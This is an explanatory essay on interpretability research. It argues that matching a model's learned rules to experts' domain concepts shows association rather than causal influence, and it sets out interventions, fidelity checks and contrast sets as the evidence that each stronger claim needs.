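# What an Interpretability Claim About Learned Rules Can Establish: Association with Domain Concepts Versus Causal Influence on Outputs

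## Rules, concepts and two meanings of "cause"

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. Many of their results are rules. For example, a research team might train a model to predict which patients will suffer a complication, obtain a list of if-then statements describing how the model decides, and then show that the statements line up with categories doctors already use. This match shows that the rules and the categories tend to occur together, but it doesn't show that the model decides as it does because of those categories.

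### Where rules come from

A *learned rule* is an if-then statement that training produced and that someone puts forward as a description of how a model decides. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) gives a simple example: if age is above 50 and blood pressure is at most 140, then risk is low. A *reported rule* is a learned rule as presented to the reader. How much trust it deserves depends first on its source.

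Some models consist of rules. A decision tree puts each case through a series of tests, and every path from the first test to a final answer is one rule, so a researcher can copy the rules directly from the model. A random forest is a collection of such trees that vote on the answer. Andrienko and colleagues extracted 9,939 distinct rules from a forest of 100 trees trained to distinguish four kinds of fishing-vessel movement. Each rule is readable, but there are too many for a person to read them all in practice.

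A neural network computes with numerical weights rather than explicit rules, so researchers fit a second model, made of rules, to the network's behaviour. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of 30 networks that predicts arm lymphedema, a swelling of the arm, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. An extraction algorithm produced 207 rules to represent the ensemble, with an average of 3.5 conditions each. It built each rule by repeatedly adding the condition that most raised *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the rule gives the same answer as the network. The algorithm therefore selected rules for agreeing with the network's outputs, and such agreement is only a form of association.

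Unlike older models, language models can be asked how they make decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models (trained them further) to make risky choices and then asked them to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which the models could then report accurately. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit that experiment with strong controls. They add, as Plunkett's team had, that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring the decision as it happens. Models' reports can also fail to match their behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a repeat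 of the experiment in which one lightly tuned model scored 0.82 on deciding by its trained preferences but only about 0.25 on reporting them faithfully.

### Why an expert's recognition persuades

A *domain concept* is a category that experts in a field already use, such as ischaemia (a shortage of blood supply to a tissue) or lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat). *Post hoc contextualisation* means relating learned rules to such concepts after training to make the rules easier to understand. Umbrico and colleagues do this by grouping the network's many inputs into clinically meaningful factors. They reason, sensibly, that a patient cannot do much with raw rules.

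An expert's recognition of a rule is some evidence that the model has found something real in the data. The model could have learned any number of absurd regularities, so if it learned one that a cardiologist would have written down unprompted, that is probably not a coincidence. But recognition doesn't establish which feature of the data the rule uses, because several features usually occur together. Very ill patients have abnormal readings, receive particular treatments and lie on particular wards, and a rule that uses any one of these will remind an expert of the one the expert cares about.

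*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), for example, compared clinicians' estimates of patients' risk of death with the risk an algorithm had learned from hospital records. The most important variable for both was PaO2/FiO2, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The clinicians were reasoning from physiology, while the algorithm was using the ratio as a proxy for intubation (whether the patient had a breathing tube).

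Four machine-learning experts reviewed Andrienko and colleagues' method. One said his trust rose when he saw that the rules for related classes, such as anchoring and leaving port, lay close together on a map of the rule set, but all four warned against over-interpretation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, separates plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires an explanation to be understandable and, separately, faithful. An expert's recognition of a rule is good evidence that the rule is plausible but very little evidence that it is faithful, because the expert has looked at the rule and not at the model.

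### Seeing and doing

A concept *c* is associated with a model's output *y* if p(y | c), the probability of the output among cases where the concept is present, differs from the probability among cases where it is absent. An *intervention* deliberately changes the concept, and p(y | do(c)) is the probability of the output when somebody sets the concept to be present. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who treats association and intervention as the lower two of three levels of causal question. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), written for economists, contrasts the outcome we would see if X happened to equal x with the outcome we would see if we set X to x.

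*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on by hand cannot infer either from the fact that it is running. Before anyone intervenes, the joint probability of all the variables is a product of factors, one of which is P(sprinkler | season). Turning the sprinkler on by hand removes that factor, because the season no longer affects whether the sprinkler runs, and leaves the others unchanged.

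A concept or feature is a *driver* of a model's output if changing it, while holding other specified things fixed, changes the output. Calling a concept a driver is therefore a claim about p(y | do(c)). A table of how often rules and concepts coincide gives only p(y | c).

### An invented example: rings, halogens and fat

Suppose a hypothetical model predicts whether molecules are toxic using a single rule, which fires on any molecule with three or more rings and a halogen, such as chlorine. The rule fires on 200 out of 1,000 molecules. A chemist finds that 180 of those 200 (90%) are highly lipophilic, or fat-soluble, compared with 160 of the other 800 (20%). The finding makes chemical sense because fat-soluble molecules pass easily into cells, and the chemist writes that the model has learned to detect lipophilicity.

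Grouping the same counts by lipophilicity, instead of by whether the model fires, gives the quantities defined above. The model fires on 180 of the 340 highly lipophilic molecules (53%) and on 20 of the other 660 (3%), a stronger association than most published ones.

Suppose we now raise the lipophilicity of each molecule while keeping its rings and halogens fixed, perhaps by lengthening a carbon chain elsewhere. No output can change, because the rule has no term for lipophilicity. The model still fires on the same 200 molecules, 20% of the total, and lowering every molecule's lipophilicity instead also gives 20%. Lipophilicity is associated with the model's output only because rings and halogens, which trigger the rule, also tend to make a molecule more fat-soluble.

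A different model could have produced the chemist's table by estimating lipophilicity directly and firing above a cut-off. Its estimates are imperfect and its cut-off is high, so it also fires on 200 molecules, of which 180 are highly lipophilic. If we assume for simplicity that its errors are random and unrelated to anything else about a molecule, then giving every molecule a lipophilicity drawn from the high group would make the model fire on about 53% of them. Drawing from the rest would make it fire on about 3%.

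| Probability that the model fires | Rings-and-halogen model | Lipophilicity-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity happens to be high, p(y \| c) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Lipophilicity happens not to be high, p(y \| not c) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Someone sets it high, p(y \| do(c)) | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Someone sets it lower, p(y \| do(not c)) | 0.20 | 0.03 |

No amount of extra data of the kind in the top two rows would distinguish these models. Even a million molecules would only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise.

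The test depends on holding rings and halogens fixed. Had the chemist raised lipophilicity by adding chlorine atoms, the rings-and-halogen model would have started firing on molecules that previously had three rings but no halogen. This would have looked like proof that lipophilicity drives the output, even though the edit had also added a halogen and the model was responding to that.

### The literal condition and its name

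In a rule-based model, the literal conditions of the rules cause the output by construction. The concept someone uses to name those conditions does not necessarily cause it, and even careful researchers sometimes move from a claim about the conditions to a claim about the concept.

Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, learned rules for classes of chemical compound directly from example molecules. One class was the 6β-hydroxy steroids, where β describes how a group of atoms at position 6 sits in space. The vocabulary available for the rules had no term for β. It had the codes R and S, which come from a different naming system and do not consistently correspond to α and β, although in this dataset most 6β steroids carry the code R. The authors therefore say that they would accept "the atom at position 6 has code R" as a good rule for the class. A chemist reading that rule would naturally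 gloss it as "β configuration", and on most of these molecules the gloss would hold. For a steroid where the code and the configuration part company, the rule goes by the code. (At least two of the system's three settings failed to find this rule. One dropped the spatial condition altogether, and only 60% of the molecules it picked out belonged to the class. Another added a needless demand about a neighbouring atom and missed a third of the true members.)

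A rule that is part of a model helps determine the output by construction, but this guarantee has limits. In a random forest, a single rule contributes one tree's vote, so breaking one of its conditions may not change the forest's answer. Flügel and Mossakowski's rule for pyrazoles requires two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond, but it applies only to molecules that a neural network has already classified as diazoles, a broader family. The rule therefore doesn't show everything that determines the output. The guarantee is weaker still for rules extracted from a network, because their conditions determine the output of the rule set, and only fidelity connects the rule set to the network.

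To study the network itself, researchers work with its *activations*, the numbers it computes between a given input and its output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a domain concept, from those activations. If it succeeds, the property is *decodable*. *Ablation* means removing a component, or a piece of information, from the network and measuring the effect on the output. Probing is an example of seeing, in the terms used above, while ablation is an example of doing. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, so high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information a probe decodes.

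*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) illustrates how wide that gap can be. Its experiments intervened on the internal computation of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had happened. Probes recovered the intervention from the activations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own reports were indistinguishable from random guessing, so the information was present in the activations but had no detectable effect on the reports.

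### Causes of the output and causes in the world

So far "cause" has meant a cause of the model's output. People also use the word for a cause of the outcome being predicted, and the same factor can have opposite effects on the two.

The standard case comes from a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could stay out of hospital. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a rule-based system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when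 they trained a newer model on one of the project's datasets. That model adds up a separate, visible term for each feature, so they could point to the asthma term and show how to delete it or reverse its sign.

Changing the asthma entry from no to yes lowers the risk these models predict, so asthma does influence their outputs. This does not show that asthma protects anyone from pneumonia. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the error to the choice of what to predict. The physicians needed the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care, but the records held deaths under the care that patients actually got. Whether asthma lowers or raises the risk again depends on what one holds fixed. Asthmatics died less often with care varying as it did in those hospitals, but they would have died more often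 if care had been equal.

Ordinary training does not push a model towards real-world causes. As *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains, a predictive model may rely on causes of the outcome, on its effects, and on variables that help to reconstruct an unrecorded influence, since all of these improve prediction. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the effect of changing a feature in a model "inherently association". Changing a feature is an intervention on the model, but the model's output still summarises which things went together in its training data. Cheng and colleagues work out conditions under which such an effect does indicate a direct cause of the real outcome, and unobserved features are among the limits on those conditions.

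A property can also contribute to toxicity without influencing the model's output. Lipophilicity may well help to make molecules toxic, but the output of the rings-and-halogen model would still not depend on it. Editing the molecules given to the model establishes what drives its output, while finding out what poisons cells requires experiments on cells.

The two meanings of "cause" nearly coincide when a model's output determines what happens in the world, a case that *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses. If a bank lets a model decide who gets a loan, whatever causes the model's output also causes the applicant to receive the loan or be refused. Whether the applicant would have repaid it still depends on causes outside the model.

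## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

Suppose researchers train a neural network to predict which patients will develop complications after surgery. They extract this rule from the network: if C-reactive protein (a protein that rises in the blood during inflammation) is above 100 mg/L and temperature is above 38.5 °C, predict a complication. They report that the network "learned rules about inflammation". This claim can mean at least six things, and each needs its own evidence.

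### Six claims in one sentence

In the table, f(x) is the model's output for case x, r(x) is the rule's output, and c is inflammation. Several rows require a *matched control*, which means repeating the procedure on something random of the same size, such as a rule with arbitrary conditions that fires equally often.

| What the sentence might mean | Quantity to estimate | Least evidence that supports it | Finding that would refute it |
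|---|---|---|---|
| The rule reproduces the model's outputs | Fidelity, p(r(x) = f(x)), over a stated population of cases | Agreement on cases that played no part in extracting the rule, well above what a constant answer achieves | Agreement on such cases no better than a constant answer's |
| The rule goes together with inflammation | p(c \| rule fires) − p(c \| rule does not fire) | Independent diagnoses, both for cases where the rule fires and for cases where it does not | Equal rates of inflammation, or a gap that matched random rules also show |
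| Inflammation is decodable from the model | A probe's accuracy on unseen cases, minus a control's | A probe fitted on some cases and scored on others, with a matched control | Accuracy no better than the control's |
| Changing inflammation changes the output on the tested inputs | Average change in f(x) when somebody sets c and holds specified things fixed | An intervention on those inputs, with a matched control | No change, or an equal change under the control |
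| It also does so on new inputs | The same average over a named, wider population of inputs | The same intervention, unaltered, on a fresh sample from that population | An effect that vanishes or reverses there |
| Inflammation causes complications | Average change in patients' complication rate when somebody changes their inflammation | A randomised trial, or patient records plus causal assumptions that the researchers defend | A well-run trial in which reducing inflammation leaves the complication rate unchanged |

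Claims further down the table are harder to establish, but proving one does not prove those above it. Inflammation may well cause complications in patients without affecting the model's output, just as fat-solubility could poison cells without affecting the toxicity model's output. The network's output may also depend on inflammation even though the extracted rule matches the network poorly.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

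Pearl's hierarchy has a third level above association and intervention, the *counterfactual*, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a headache. Asking whether an aspirin will cure it is a question about intervention, while asking afterwards whether the aspirin stopped it is a counterfactual question.

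They use an invented drug to show how far the answers can diverge. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if a health official gave everyone the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. A counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, and the answer is only about 2%.

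No analysis of the records could have revealed the harm without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every causal system, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. In one of their examples, half of all patients receive a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The records would be identical whether the treatment does nothing or a quarter of all patients are people it would cure but who never get it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

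A trial would settle that question but might leave a counterfactual one open. If equal shares of patients survive with and without a drug, the drug may affect nobody, or it may save as many people as it kills. Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that we cannot re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

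Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observational data, and often do, by adding assumptions about which variables influence which. The conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. For the surgical model, fidelity, co-occurrence and decodability are all associations, while the remaining claims concern interventions on the model or on patients.

### Deciding what to estimate

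In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's levels to interpretability research on language models. They want researchers to state their *estimand*, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. A probe's accuracy is one estimand, and the change in output after an intervention is another.

An estimand about an intervention also needs an *intervention class*, the set of manipulations that count. The surgical records have no entry for inflammation, only for its signs. Suppose the network behaves as the rule describes, and a patient has a C-reactive protein of 20 and a normal temperature. Raising the protein alone to 150 leaves the prediction unchanged, because the temperature condition still fails. Raising both makes the network predict a complication. So "changing inflammation changes the output" is false for this patient under one intervention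 class and true under the other. Researchers could also overwrite the network's activations or edit its weights, which might produce different results.

An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. An estimand is *identifiable* if all hypotheses consistent with the evidence and assumptions give it the same value. Evidence can therefore be insufficient because it comes from too low a level, or because it comes from the right level but still leaves several answers possible.

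Their main worked example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Researchers might record the activations h at some layer and find that they predict whether the model refuses (y), so that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This would justify saying that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer could have computed something else, such as whether the prompt mentions weapons, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

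To test for an effect, the researchers replace the activations with chosen values, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare p(y | do(h)) with p(y). If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal). To test a counterfactual claim, the researchers start from one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse, so the answer applies only to that run.

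Joshi and colleagues doubt that current methods can answer most counterfactual questions. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Following Pearl, they require three steps: infer the background conditions of the original run, change the activations, and recompute the output with those conditions fixed. In their view, *activation patching*, which overwrites activations with values from another run, performs only the second step.

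This seems too strict for the question as they put it. Anyone with the model's weights can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change only layer 5, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves note that a person who knows a system's mechanisms can compute any causal quantity directly. The doubt is much more reasonable when the question is about a concept. To say what the model would have answered without the concept of France, someone must first decide which activations make up that concept and what should replace them, and the weights don't determine either choice.

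### Where the usual reading goes too far

Joshi and colleagues identify three kinds of method whose results people tend to over-read. One is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations using a few entries at a time from a large learned dictionary of features. Researchers can reconstruct the activations from this compact description, but a different dictionary might do equally well. Reconstruction alone therefore doesn't support the claim researchers would like to make, that the features are the model's own concepts.

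In automated interpretation, a language model writes a short description of when a feature is active, and researchers check whether the description predicts the feature's activity on unseen text. Accurate predictions show that the description is associated with the activity, but not what the feature does in the computation. Similarly, an expert's name for a learned rule, such as "inflammation", may predict very well when the rule fires without showing what the rule does in the computation.

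The third method, circuit discovery, searches for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is responsible for some behaviour. Here the researchers do intervene, by ablating the circuit. If this changes the output on the tested prompts, the circuit has a causal influence on those outputs, though another part of the network might have just as much.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often wording exceeds evidence. They compared the level of each paper's method with the level its language suggested, and found that 47–54% of claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, depending on how they treated conventional phrases. This estimate is rough because language models did the main classification, and agreement among seven of them on the strength of the wording fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

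The word "encodes" is ambiguous. The instructions for classifying claims put "the model encodes X" at the counterfactual level, so a claim that used the word to describe a probing result was counted as two levels too strong. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which a probe can support. Since even people who have thought hard about the word use it in two ways, an author would do better to write "is decodable from" or "changes the output when we alter it".

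### Information that the model does not use

Recent experiments show that a probe can decode a quantity from a model's activations without finding a direction that influences the model's outputs. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes probes trained to read quantities, including the odds of a rule, from models that learn from examples in their prompt. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the models' behaviour. Pushing them along the directions in which the activations varied with the quantity shifted the behaviour steadily with the size of the push, while pushes of the same size in random directions had no such effect. The probes' directions were almost at right angles to the ones that worked. A probe needs only a direction that predicts the label, and there may be many such directions.

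*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two families of language model, the circuits that produced a probe's reading of a concept did not overlap causally with the circuits that generated the answer. A researcher who studied the circuit behind such a probe would therefore learn about a part of the model that was not producing its answers.

Even decodability and a successful intervention together can mislead. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in three language models. In one model, Qwen, ablating five heads badly damaged clock-time arithmetic but did much less damage to other tasks. Quirke could decode the type of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many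 researchers would conclude from these results that the head represents the operation, addition or subtraction.

Quirke then moved the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If those activations encoded "add", the model should have switched to adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in the control, where the activations came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The transplant had moved something general about the prompt, though without the control the result would have looked like evidence that the activations encoded "add".

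Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method detected transferable information in simpler settings where it was known to exist, but this does not prove it would have detected it here. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that these heads carry a portable "add" signal, but it leaves open whether other parts of the models do.

### When the intervention works and several explanations survive

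In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard causal tests are enough to identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits in this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and many of these circuits could be interpreted as more than one sequence of logic gates.

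They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Each algorithm matched perfectly in several places. These explanations contradict one another about what the network computes and where, and more of the same evidence would not have helped decide between them.

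*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with interchangeable functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem is not limited to toy networks. Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, has the same problem. Suppose that adding the vector v makes a model more polite, and that adding another vector n never changes the output. Then adding v + n or v + 2n works as well as adding v. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour, so the effect alone cannot show which direction, if any, the model uses for politeness.

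Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how much choice remains. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three small language models, this made the model favour the intermediate step over the right answer for 28 of 32 questions, while overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

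So the 12 neurons matter, but Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer to the *Lion King* question in one model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer alone. Someone who had found only one of those subsets might easily have called it the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe this error as inferring necessity from sufficiency. The intervention shows that altering these neurons is enough to change the answer, but not whether the model could work without them.

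Another of Yavuz's experiments raises a more serious problem for attaching concepts to components. A model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and new countries. These findings would usually count as evidence that the neurons store facts about capitals, but the answers barely changed when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. The model relied on a roughly constant signal, and setting it to zero disrupted the calculation.

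The evidence researchers need depends on the claim. To show that a concept is *a* driver of the output, they need one successful, well-controlled intervention, even if there are other drivers. To claim they have found *the* rule or *the* mechanism, they must rule out the alternatives or say which ones remain. Some researchers hold that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control, in which case several incompatible explanations may all be acceptable.

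### A label depends on what it was compared with

Researchers decide that a feature means "honesty" by comparing its activity on honest and dishonest examples. Joshi and colleagues call these examples a *contrast set* and point out that the label applies to the feature and the contrast set together. If the honest examples are also formal and the dishonest ones casual, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well.

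The surgical model could have the same problem. Suppose the researchers test a feature of the network on 100 patients with bacterial pneumonia and 100 healthy people. It is active for 95 of the patients and 5 of the healthy people, so they call it the inflammation feature. But everyone with pneumonia in this sample has both inflammation and an infection, and every healthy person has neither, so any score for "inflammation" would be the same for "infection".

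A third group of patients could separate the two labels. Patients in a flare of rheumatoid arthritis have inflammation, usually without an infection. If the feature is active in 90 out of 100 such patients, "infection" is a poor label, and if it is active in only 5, "inflammation" is a poor label. If it is active in about half, neither label is adequate, and the researchers should look for what distinguishes those patients from the rest. Even a clear result for "inflammation" separates it only from infection. The feature could still be tracking fever or how ill the patient is, and each of these needs its own comparison.

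An intervention built from the same contrast set has the same ambiguity. Researchers often build a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for one group of examples from those for the other. A vector built from pneumonia patients and healthy people would contain the differences in both inflammation and infection. Adding it might reliably raise the predicted risk of complications, but the researchers still would not know which of the two had raised it.

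## Checking that the reported rules are the model's own

Choosing between "inflammation" and "infection" as a label for the surgical model's rule is worthwhile only if the network behaves as the rule describes. An extraction algorithm returns rules even when they fit the network poorly, and a language model will nearly always answer when asked how it decides. Researchers therefore need to check the rule before naming it, and the right checks depend on where the rule came from.

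### Fidelity and the inputs that test it

To compute the fidelity of an extracted rule, researchers run the rule and the model on the same n unseen inputs and count the matches:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[r(x) = f(x)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The comparison uses the model's actual outputs, including its mistakes. A rule that predicts complications better than the network does may be useful, but it does not accurately describe the network.

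Some rule sets give no answer for some inputs, and a score that leaves those inputs out makes the rules look better than they are. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) tested Anchors, a popular method that writes a rule for each prediction, on networks trained with breast cancer data. A small selection of its rules had a precision of 0.98, so they were nearly always right about the network when they applied. But their F1 score, which also penalises inputs that no rule covers, was 0.70.

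High fidelity on a full set of inputs can still hide a different decision process. Suppose the surgical network doesn't use temperature at all. It predicts a complication when C-reactive protein is above 100 and the patient is in intensive care, while the reported rule requires the same protein level and a fever. Most feverish patients with high protein are in intensive care, so the two usually agree:

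| Number of patients | Reported rule (fever) | Network (intensive care) |
|---|---|---|
| 825 | No complication | No complication |
| 125 | Complication | Complication |
| 25 | Complication | No complication |
| 25 | No complication | Complication |

The reported rule has a fidelity of 95%, compared with 85% for always answering "no complication". On the 50 patients who had either fever or intensive care but not both, its fidelity is zero.

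More generally, if two candidate rules, A and B, give yes-or-no outputs, then wherever they agree, they are either both right about the model or both wrong. The difference in their overall fidelity therefore comes entirely from the inputs on which they disagree. If d is the share of such inputs, and a and b are the two rules' fidelities on them, the difference is d × (a − b). When d is 5%, even a rule that matches the model on all of these inputs beats the other by only 5 percentage points, and a random test sample of 200 patients would include only about ten for whom the rules give different outputs.

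Researchers should write down at least one rival rule, perhaps by rerunning the extraction without the favoured feature, and collect inputs for which the rival and the reported rule predict different outputs. If the records contain no such inputs, researchers can invent patients, because the network can process made-up inputs too. The invented patients should still be plausible, since the network's output for a patient with a temperature of 50 °C would reveal little about how it processes real cases.

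It is also useful to test the rules on inputs the model gets wrong. An accurate rule will usually agree with an accurate model just because both are right, but this can't explain agreement on the model's mistakes. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extracted rules from small language models that they had fine-tuned to classify text, for example as toxic or sarcastic. They translated the classifiers' activations into vocabulary words, such as "amazing" or "worse", which could be active even when the text did not contain them. Rules using 16 of these words matched the classifiers' answers on 88.8% of new texts, averaged over six yes-or-no tasks. Always giving the most common answer matched at most 57.2% on any task.

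The classifiers were right on 85.5% to 98.0% of texts, depending on the task. On 281 texts where they were wrong, the rules matched their answers only 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Gao and colleagues also refitted the rules' weights to the correct answers instead of the classifiers'. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7% overall and 63.7% on the mistakes. The refitted rules were not entirely independent of the classifiers, because they still used words chosen with the help of the classifiers' predictions. Even so, overall fidelity would have been nearly the same if the weights had described only the texts' true categories and nothing specific to the classifiers.

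In a further experiment, they kept the rules but replaced the classifiers' internal readings with guesses from a separate, much smaller text model. Fidelity was 91.1% or 93.3%, depending on how they trained the small model. The higher figure did not come from reconstructing the classifiers' readings more accurately. A rule set can therefore gain fidelity without describing the classifiers' process any more accurately.

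### Rules that collide and conditions that do nothing

A rule-based model needs no fidelity check, because the rules are the model, but reading one rule in isolation can still mislead. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses logic solvers to look for two kinds of defect in rules from standard software.

*Negative overlap* occurs when two rules with different answers can fire on the same input. Suppose one rule predicts a complication when C-reactive protein is above 100 and another predicts none when the patient is under 40. A 30-year-old with a protein level of 150 satisfies both, so the output depends on how the model resolves the conflict. A rule's conditions guarantee the output if no opposing rule can fire alongside it, but they may not if one can.

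Siala and colleagues found that about 50% of pairs of rules with different answers overlapped in rule sets learned with the program Orange, compared with 99% for another program, Boomer. Boomer's overlaps are intentional because it adds up the contributions of many rules to improve accuracy, but they also mean that hardly any single Boomer rule explains an output. These percentages count pairs for which a conflicting input is logically possible; they don't measure how often real inputs trigger a conflict.

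CFIRE extracts rules for each possible answer separately, so rules for different answers can apply to the same input. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the CFIRE study, measured how often this happens on actual data. With one version of the method on a credit dataset, rules conflicted for 79.3% of inputs, even though the rule sets had an average F1 of 0.87. Fidelity was high because CFIRE uses the rule with the best record whenever several apply. Deleting rules that were seldom chosen in these conflicts cut the number of conflicted inputs by roughly a third to a half on average, with almost no loss of fidelity on new data. This pruning is probably worth doing before naming the extracted rules, since the deleted rules add concepts to the explanation but contribute little else.

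The other defect is a *redundant condition*, which can be deleted without changing any output. Siala and colleagues give an example in which a rule requires a salary above zero and an age above 10, but only people aged 18 or over have a salary. The age condition is locally redundant because it never excludes anyone. A condition is globally redundant if other rules make up for its removal. The same rule also requires that size is not 140, but another rule gives the same answer to everyone with a salary and a size of 140, so dropping the requirement changes no output.

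Redundant conditions are very common in decision trees. Siala and colleagues trained 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, a widely used library, and their analysis finished within an hour for 175 of them. All 175 contained globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of all conditions on average. These conditions were less common in trees built by software that searches for optimal trees. They appeared in 135 of 177 trees and made up an average of 10% of the conditions in those trees. For example, a tree can separate patients by temperature and then give both groups the same answer. The split may still affect the probability the tree reports, but not the answer.

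This matters for naming because an expert who reads "age above 10" will naturally say that the rule uses age. The condition is in the model and the expert has read it correctly, but changing age alone could not alter the output through that condition.

Contradictions also occur among explanations of individual predictions. Each Anchors rule is supposed to state conditions sufficient for the model's answer, at least for similar inputs. Siala and colleagues generated these rules for four types of model on three datasets and found contradictory pairs in all 12 cases. The share of opposing pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25% to 9.38%. A neural network predicting income had 3,212 conflicting pairs. At least one rule in each conflicting pair must fail for some possible input, so a researcher should check which one fails before presenting either as the model's general rule.

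### Asking a language model for its rule

Researchers can test a language model's stated rule the same way they test an extracted one, by applying it and checking whether it gives the model's answers. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses this check on GPT-4, which had to work out from examples which objects belonged to an invented category. GPT-4 classified new objects and described its rule. The study compares the description with GPT-4's classifications and, separately, with the correct rule. Both comparisons are necessary because a model could describe the correct rule while classifying by a different one.

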